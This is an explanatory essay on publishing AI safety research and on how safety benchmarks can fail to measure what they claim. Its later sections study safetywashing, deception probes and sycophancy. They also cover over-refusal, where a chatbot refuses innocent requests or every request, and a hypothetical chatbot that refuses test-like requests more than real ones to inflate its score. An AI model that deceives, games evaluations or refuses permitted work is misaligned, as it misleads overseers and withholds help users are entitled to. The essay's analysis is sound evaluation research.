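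Some meetings are more specialised, such as SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. AAAI, one of the large general AI conferences, invited papers for a special track on AI alignment at its 2026 meeting, according to a call quoted in Language Log's *Alignment*. At the *London Alignment Workshop* (2026), researchers met for two days in March to discuss the risks of artificial general intelligence, following similar events in five other cities. Reviewers at a specialist conference are more likely to know why a definition of deception would be useful, but an employer in another field may not recognise the conference's name.

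### TMLR, a journal without deadlines

Of the existing outlets, TMLR comes closest to meeting the critics' demands. Its *Acceptance Criteria* require that accurate and convincing evidence support a paper's claims, and that some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings and could understand them. Reviewers must not reject a paper as insignificant because it sets no new benchmark record or because its method is not novel enough. If they are unsure whether anyone would be interested, they should generally assume that someone would be.

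When the evidence falls short of the claims, authors can run more experiments or claim less. The chatbot group could keep its seven-point gain and withdraw the statement that its method makes chatbots safe. Withdrawing the statement takes an afternoon, while a new experiment might take a month. A conference reviewer could accept this change, but might then decide that the smaller claim is not significant enough.

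Readers still have to be able to learn something from a negative result. TMLR says reviewers could reject, for example, a student report that repeats a published experiment without any wider insight. They could accept a systematic study of when the published method works and when it fails. The chatbot group would therefore have a better chance of publishing its tie with the baseline if it could explain what other researchers should learn from the result.

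In 2024 TMLR accepted 69% of the papers that reached a decision, or 51% if withdrawn papers and those rejected without review also count. The matching figures for ICLR in 2026 are 38.9% and 27.4%. TMLR's acceptance rate is almost twice ICLR's on either measure, although the authors and papers may differ too. The higher rate makes TMLR more attractive to authors, but an employer who values selectivity may be less impressed by an acceptance there. TMLR tries to address this by giving some papers certificates. In 2024, 22 papers received one for reproducibility, up from eight the year before.

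TMLR is not especially fast. Cho and colleagues report a median of 97 days for papers of conference length, compared with 126 days at NeurIPS 2024, and 113 days for longer papers. They blame the difficulty of finding responsive reviewers, and think 60 to 70 days would be possible if everyone kept to the timetable. An independent audit, *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take*, found that the rejection rate was about 28% almost regardless of how long papers had waited, so authors can infer little about the outcome from a long wait.

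TMLR's main advantage is that a group can submit on any day. The group that would have finished on 18 May, 12 days too late for NeurIPS, could have sent its paper to TMLR that day. If TMLR had taken its 2024 median time to decide, the group would have had a decision on 23 August, almost four months before ICLR's planned decision date and a month before NeurIPS's.

In October 2025, TMLR joined a scheme with NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR that lets some TMLR authors also present at those conferences. The journal track of NeurIPS (2025) had 34 papers, all from two other journals. In 2026 NeurIPS chose 88, of which 64 came from TMLR. TMLR published over 900 papers in 2024, so an author can't count on being chosen. Still, the student can finish a long project at its own pace and perhaps present it to the same audience.

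### A journal for alignment research

The planned journal goes much further than TMLR. *The Alignment Journal*, which announces the journal's editors and scope, describes a venue for work on making a superintelligent AI share human values. The editors began by inviting selected authors and plan to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. A submission should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The claim can be a theorem or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The editors want more negative results, including refutations of published work and failed attempts to formalise an idea, provided the authors can explain why they failed.

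They will decline most benchmark papers without review, along with evaluations that bring no conceptual advance and training methods judged mainly by performance. The chatbot group would have no chance, while the student's definition might fit well. But this policy is also a strong preference. *AxBench* might be declined because it introduced a benchmark, although its negative result was important. Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment could also be out of scope, since the journal is currently unlikely to review work on AI's effects on society. A safety researcher with good empirical work will still need the conferences or TMLR.

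The journal also plans to pay its reviewers. *An Alignment Journal* outlines one possible scheme, in which a reviewer gets $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, and a bonus for speed. An excellent review of a 20-page paper delivered two weeks early would earn $1,200, and writing a public summary of the reviewers' opinions would add $300. The organisers expect to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, and argue that this is little compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs.

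They tried a cheaper version at a small conference, at about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer authors after the meeting. Payment might attract experts who are tired of reviewing for free, though some government employees and foreign students could not accept it. The scheme would also be hard to copy at the big conferences, because at $850 a paper, reviewing the 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025 would have cost over $18 million.

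### What researchers lose outside the conferences

Researchers who leave the conferences give up criticism from people who don't share their assumptions. On a safety forum, most readers already think advanced AI could be dangerous, so they may not ask an author to defend that view. A reviewer who normally works on image recognition will ask, and the answer may improve the paper, though the reviewer may also miss the paper's point.

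The conferences are also where safety researchers can reach other machine learning researchers. Even in 2026, more than nine out of ten accepted papers at ICLR and ICML were not about safety, and their authors might never read the Alignment Forum. People who explain AI risks to the public prefer to cite peer-reviewed research, according to the organisers of the new journal. Officials and journalists may give less weight to a group's best evidence if the group only posts it online.

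Writing for this wider audience can affect what researchers say even when no reviewer is involved. Hendrycks later explained that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was meant for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of the risk of human extinction. He saved that discussion for a series of online posts. The paper went straight online, so the authors were adapting to their readers, not a conference. If all safety researchers moved to forums and preprints, those who wanted to persuade mainstream colleagues would still have to make similar compromises.

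In return, researchers who publish outside the conferences can choose their own length and form, publish loosely connected findings, and correct themselves later. That trade suits someone like Nanda, whose readers will find his work wherever he posts it, but the student with a definition of deception has no such readers yet. The student could post a preprint, collect criticism at a workshop, and then send the finished paper to TMLR, without hurrying for a deadline. Whether that plan is wise depends on the next employer, who may read the paper, may accept TMLR as equal to a conference, or may just count the NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR papers on the CV.

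## How a safety question is replaced by a benchmark question

A student who needs a NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR paper has a reason to change a question until reviewers will accept the answer. This does no harm if the student keeps track of what has changed. It becomes problem substitution when the student believes the easier question is still the original one. Other ways of simplifying a question can look the same to an observer.

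| | Does the researcher know the question has changed? | Can readers tell from the paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest simplification | Yes | Yes |
| Stated first step | Yes | Yes, and they learn how the work might lead back to the original question |
| Dressing up a paper | Yes | No |
| Problem substitution | No | No |

Suppose a group reports that its chatbot refused 348 of 400 harmful requests, or 87%. If the group claims only that its method raises refusals of requests like these, it has simplified the safety question honestly. If it also explains how it will find out whether more refusals mean less harm, it has presented the result as a first step. If it privately thinks the benchmark is nearly worthless but calls its paper "Safer Chatbots" to please reviewers, it is knowingly overstating its result. If it would release the chatbot to the public because of the 87% refusal rate, it has replaced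 the safety question with the benchmark question.

The last two groups could write the same paper, so the text can't show which of them wrote it. How people use a result is better evidence of what they believe. The difference between the groups also matters for remedies, because a rule against exaggerated claims may restrain researchers who know they are exaggerating, but sincere researchers will agree with the rule and change nothing.

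### From deception to two percentage points

A student who has defined deception starts by asking, "Does this chatbot deceive its users?" Under the student's definition, it does if it gives answers because they will make users believe something false, but nobody can observe a chatbot's reasons directly.

So the student asks instead, "Does it say things it can be shown to know are false?" Suppose the chatbot names Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked plainly, but agrees with a user who insists on Sydney. The student can then show that the chatbot had the right answer and gave a wrong one. This step is sensible because it separates dishonesty from ignorance. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) quotes a similar distinction, in which a truthful system's statements match the world and an honest system's match its own "belief".

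The new question leaves out true statements that mislead. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 30 of the 50 deceptive answers were true, so the student would now miss 60% of the deception. To catch it, people would have to read whole conversations and judge what a user would come to believe. That could take weeks the student doesn't have before a deadline, and a reviewer might object that "misleading" is too subjective to measure.

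The student still needs evidence of what the chatbot knows, and finds a public dataset of several thousand statements labelled true or false. The student feeds the statements to the chatbot, records its activations and trains a linear probe on those activations. The question is now "Can a probe separate true from false statements in this dataset?" The answer is relevant because a working probe would be some evidence that the chatbot's activations carry information about truth.

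But other people wrote the statements, and the chatbot is not talking to anyone during the test, so the probe could be 95% accurate whether or not the chatbot ever lies. The probe may also have learned to recognise something other than falsehood that accompanies it in this dataset, such as longer sentences. Deadline pressure is strongest at this step, because the dataset is ready today and collecting realistic conversations in which a chatbot might lie could take months. A reviewer can add to the pressure by asking for results on data that other groups have used.

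Finally, the standard probe scores 89% and the student's improved version scores 91%. A reviewer can fairly ask how the method compares with existing ones, and the student can answer in the remaining two weeks. The question has now become whether the student's score is two points higher. Even if the gain isn't due to luck or tuning, the extra correct answers might all be about geography, while people fear chatbots will lie about other subjects. The paper may still keep the title of its first draft, "Detecting Deception in Language Models".

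A rough calculation shows how quickly the connection can weaken. Suppose each version of the question had its own score, and each score had a correlation of 0.7 with the next. If the first and last of the four scores are connected only through the two between them, their correlation is 0.7³, or about 0.34. With 0.9 at every step, it would be about 0.73. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of weakening as a "proxy chain" and points out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

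The student is invented, but part of this sequence happens in real research. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. According to Ren and colleagues, researchers commonly use it in experiments about deception. A chatbot that repeats a misconception learned from its training data is wrong, but it hasn't deceived anyone in the student's sense.

### Safety scores that rise with general capability

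Ren and colleagues wanted to know how many safety benchmarks mostly measure a model's general capabilities. Their main analysis used 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, including school mathematics and medical questions. They combined each model's 12 scores into one capabilities score, a weighted sum with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. This score captured about 71% of the variation. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capabilities score.

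Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues therefore took a similar correlation between a safety benchmark and capability as a sign that the two were hardly distinct, and treated correlations below 0.40 as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
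| QuALITY | Supervising systems that surpass their supervisors | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safety training | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −0.50 |
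| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general model capabilities. A company could raise its scores on these by training a larger model, without doing any safety research, and present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", whether or not it is intentional. When the people making the claim believe it, it is also problem substitution.

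The choice of benchmark can reverse the conclusion about whether larger models are more honest. As models became more capable, their scores tended to improve on TruthfulQA but worsen on sycophancy benchmarks.

Two formulas for the same property can differ in how closely they track a model's general ability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with the accuracy of language models, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. The first is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and the second is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their calibration error is zero. But their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and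 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Judged by the Brier score, the second model looks much better calibrated, but only because it answers more questions correctly.

In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an online summary of the study by its authors, one reader pointed out that more capable models also tend to be newer and may have had more safety training, so a high correlation could reflect how companies happened to build them. Someone could also lower the correlation by picking models with more safety training. A co-author agreed that the correlations aren't causal and depend on the models chosen, but defended them as a practical starting point for asking which problems will remain as models improve.

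A high correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid. More capable models may be better at recognising moral norms, in which case a good test of that skill would correlate closely with capability. Ren and colleagues accept this, and conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that making models larger won't solve. Their advice concerns where effort is useful, not whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

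The lower correlations are also uncertain. With 26 unrelated models, chance alone would produce correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.2 (1/√25), and models from the same family aren't unrelated. The true correlations behind the 0.29 and −0.31 in the table could therefore easily be zero, but the one behind the 0.8 could not. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, which compared safety benchmarks for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools). Two of the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models.

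A later paper, *PropensityBench* (2025), reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and a measure of safety based on agents' behaviour. It measured capability by the ranking from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Ren and colleagues had treated the same ranking as a safety benchmark, specifically a test of alignment.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses Ren and colleagues' data to compare safety benchmarks whose scores don't rise with capability. The results of many of these benchmarks barely agreed, with the clear exception of three jailbreak tests that share a single list of harmful behaviours. A benchmark can therefore measure something other than capability without anyone knowing what that is.

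### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates two classic requirements with mathematical reasoning. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should agree to some degree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

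Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Among the rest, capability benchmarks for the same concept mostly ranked the models in a similar order, but safety benchmarks often didn't. For refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content, the correlations between two tests of the same concept were often close to zero or negative. The chatbot group could therefore gain seven points on one refusal benchmark and lose points on another.

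The bias benchmark BBQ includes questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

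Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two benchmarks were more likely to give similar results if they used the same format than if they tested the same concept, especially when another language model graded the answers. Switching from multiple choice to graded answers may therefore change a group's ranking of models more than switching to a different concept would.

The safety tests may agree only weakly because "bias" covers several unrelated problems, so weak agreement doesn't prove that the tests are bad, and Desai and colleagues decline to call them poorly made. If "bias" does cover unrelated problems, a paper that reports one score as a measure of it needs a better argument for using that word.

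Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how carefully researchers make this argument. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and three language-processing conferences. Of these papers, 78% defined what they set out to measure, but 48% of those definitions were contested or unclear. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Two reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

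The review covered every kind of language model benchmark, and only 8% of them were about alignment. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. In 79% of them, the only or main result was the share of answers that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harm, and only 14 of those justified the distinction with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

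Refusal rates have this problem. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Yu and colleagues note that researchers generally measure safety as refusals of harmful questions. They suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests a model doesn't refuse by how often people make them. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful content. Self-harm requests made up about 0.05% of a large sample of real conversations, and hateful ones about 0.14%. The estimated rate of unrefused requests is therefore about 1 in 100,000 for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate, although the refusal rates are similar. Their estimates for violence and sexual content don't follow from the inputs they list. Even the adjusted rate doesn't measure harm, because it treats a rude joke and instructions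 for violence alike.

A benchmark score can also mislead if a model behaves differently on requests that look like tests. Suppose 300 of the chatbot group's 400 requests look like test questions, and the chatbot refuses all of them. It refuses only 48 of the other 100, which look as if real users wrote them. The benchmark score is still 348 out of 400, or 87%, but the refusal rate in real use would be nearer 48%.

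*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied this kind of recognition in 37 open models with eight experiments. Its central claim is that there are several kinds of awareness, and that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which kind they measured. If so, a group can't rule out the problem by showing that its chatbot fails one test of recognition. The numbers in the chatbot example are made up, and it is unclear what share of real benchmark results depends on recognition.

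### Image defences at ICLR 2018

The nine defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined are a clear example of passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Each was supposed to protect an image classifier from an attacker who knew everything about it and could make tiny changes to a picture. The safety question was whether any such attacker could fool the classifier, but the papers that proposed the defences tested only particular attacks.

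Seven of the defences made the usual attacks fail without removing the classifier's mistakes. The attacks search for a harmful change by following a mathematical signal from the classifier, and these defences spoiled the signal. When Athalye and colleagues repaired the evaluation, accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. These figures are for each defence alone, although some of the papers combined theirs with other protection. An ordinary classifier of the same kind gets about 95% on unaltered pictures from CIFAR-10, the dataset that most of the papers used.

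Athalye and colleagues kept to the limits that each paper had set for attackers. They also stress that the task is uneven, because a critic needs only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that none can succeed. A nine-page paper can't show this by reporting results against a list of attacks, however long the list is.

The seven research groups may well have been sincere. Athalye and colleagues explain that a defence can spoil the signal as an unintended side effect of its design. A researcher who sees the standard attack fail two weeks before a deadline has good reason to be pleased and little time to check why it failed. But nobody has shown that this happened, and the seven groups may have had different reasons.

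The other two defences didn't depend on the flaw. Both used adversarial training, which trains a classifier on altered pictures. The better-known of the two kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, and its claims held up. Its original evaluation had also included all the checks that Athalye and colleagues recommend for detecting a spoiled signal. One check lets the attacker change the picture without limit. Accuracy should then fall to zero, and if it doesn't, the attack is too weak to test the defence.

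Today's safety benchmarks only partly reflect this lesson. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test only for known risks, mostly with prepared triggers such as a fixed set of jailbreaks. Another 33 test for new examples of risks that people already anticipate. A developer who knows a fixed set can train a chatbot against it, and the chatbot may then resist those jailbreaks and few others. The review includes older benchmarks, so new ones may be better.

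NeurIPS has changed its rules more clearly. Its *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) include a contribution type for auditing and stress-testing evaluations. Reviewers in that track should count exposing a failure as originality, and a new benchmark or measure doesn't have to beat a baseline. They must also check which claims a dataset supports, under what assumptions and with what limits. A paper like the one by Athalye and colleagues would now have an obvious place at NeurIPS. However, these checks don't apply to papers that propose a new defence in the main track.

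### How over-refusal tests improved the question

Researchers can also learn from a benchmark that they asked the wrong question. A chatbot that refuses every request scores 400 out of 400 on the group's benchmark, though it is useless. The usual refusal tests can't distinguish it from a chatbot that refuses only harmful requests.

To fix this, researchers introduced over-refusal benchmarks, which contain requests that sound dangerous but are innocent, such as how to kill a process that is slowing down a computer. In Desai and colleagues' data, models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal, and the two sets of results were less alike than those for any other pair of concepts. Results on one over-refusal benchmark, OR-Bench, were far more similar to results on other over-refusal tests than to results on tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, so it seems to measure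 something distinct from those abilities.

Adding the second benchmark lets the chatbot group test whether its method helps the chatbot tell harmful requests from innocent ones, which is closer to what the group originally wanted to know. If refusals of harmful requests rise from 80% to 87% while refusals of innocent ones rise from 5% to 25%, the method has mostly made the chatbot more likely to refuse any request.

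The trade-off may not apply to agents. Wang and colleagues found almost no relation across 18 models between how well a model avoided carrying out harmful tasks and how well it recognised harmless records of agents' behaviour. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because judging a record is a different task from deciding whether to refuse a request.

### Checks for researchers and reviewers

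One useful check is to ask whether a perfect score would settle the original question. If the student's classifier were right about every statement in the dataset, the student would still not know whether the chatbot had ever deceived a user. Hardly any safety benchmark passes this check, so failing it can't be a reason to reject a paper. But a reviewer can fairly ask the authors to list what they still wouldn't know even with a perfect score. An author who has simplified honestly should be able to do this in a few minutes, yet Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of 210 safety benchmarks came with a statement of the risks they left out.

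Before running an experiment, authors can also write down what result would change their minds. The student might decide to call the chatbot deceptive if it contradicts its own earlier answers in more than 2% of conversations where a false answer would please the user. This threshold may be wrong, but the result can now go against the student's expectations. If the student's opinion about deception would stay the same whether the score was 91% or 51%, the experiment doesn't test for deception.

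A third question is whether the authors chose the measure before they planned for the deadline. Reviewers can't see this, but researchers can check it themselves if they keep dated notes. Wang and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses before each stage of data collection. They still described all their analyses as exploratory, because nobody had independently dated the notes and earlier results influenced later stages. A measure chosen late can still be a good one, since the original plan may have been impossible, but the authors should reread their first draft and check whether the title still fits.

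Reviewers can often work out by hand how a trivial strategy would score on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues did this for R-Judge, which tests whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of agents at work. Its main score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right with the share of unsafe records that a model catches. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" without reading them gets 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

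A weak model can also look safe because it can't do much. On AgentHarm, a model's safety score depends on how much of each harmful task it completes, so it doesn't distinguish refusals from failed attempts. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest of the 18 models Wang and colleagues compared, had the best score. It may have refused more often, or it may have tried and failed. Reporting refusals alongside completed tasks would help readers tell which.

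New benchmarks need to be compared with old ones too. Desai and colleagues have published their models' answers and scores, so a group can run some of the same models on its new test and see which existing tests give similar results. Ren and colleagues also want authors to report how strongly scores on a new benchmark correlate with general capability. For a benchmark with a few hundred questions, a group could run both checks in the final weeks before a deadline, though one short of time may prefer to add another baseline.

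### Whether the conferences are to blame

The cases so far show that safety researchers often measure something other than what they care about, but they don't show why. Ren and colleagues suggest three causes of safetywashing: people may treat any work by a well-known safety team as safety research, companies may want to look responsible, and researchers may describe ordinary work as safety research to get grants. None of these causes involves conferences, and Ren and colleagues didn't measure how common any of them is.

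Convenience is an obvious alternative explanation to deadlines. Bean and colleagues found that 12% of benchmarks took their questions only from datasets that were easy to obtain. Yu and colleagues think that most safety benchmarks use prepared prompts because these are easy to measure. Even without deadlines, the student would be tempted to use a public dataset of true and false statements, and some parts of deception would still be hard to measure however long the project lasted.

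Companies make similar mistakes in documents that are not peer reviewed. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on one half of BBQ as a safety metric, although that half was included only as a comparison for the other. So researchers can misuse a safety score even when they don't have to satisfy conference reviewers. But conferences may still contribute indirectly, because a company that needs a bias score quickly will probably pick a benchmark that conference papers have made familiar.

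The evidence from ICLR 2018 is similarly ambiguous. Reviewers accepted seven defences with flawed evaluations, so peer review at least failed to prevent the mistake. But the same conference, with the same deadline, also accepted a defence with a careful evaluation, so the conference alone can't explain the flawed ones.

Bengio's students, who asked for an idea they could finish in two months, come closer to what the critics describe, but they had no original question to replace. Ngo and colleagues had one and kept it when they reframed their paper. Neither case shows a researcher replacing a question because of a deadline or a review and failing to notice.

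The existing surveys can't supply such an example either. Bean and colleagues took all 445 papers from conferences, so they couldn't compare them with papers published elsewhere. If conferences cause substitution, conference papers should have a wider gap between their stated question and their measure than papers of similar quality in TMLR, which has no submission deadlines. The gap should also widen between a group's first plan and its final submission, particularly after reviewers ask for more comparisons. If convenience or funding is the main cause, the gap should be about as wide in TMLR, and most of it should already be present in the first plan.

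Researchers could use ICLR's public submissions, reviews and revisions to check whether authors who were asked for more experiments narrowed their question and, if so, whether they changed the title and conclusions to match. The researchers would also need the authors' early notes to find out what happened before the first submission, when a deadline is most likely to affect the choice of question.
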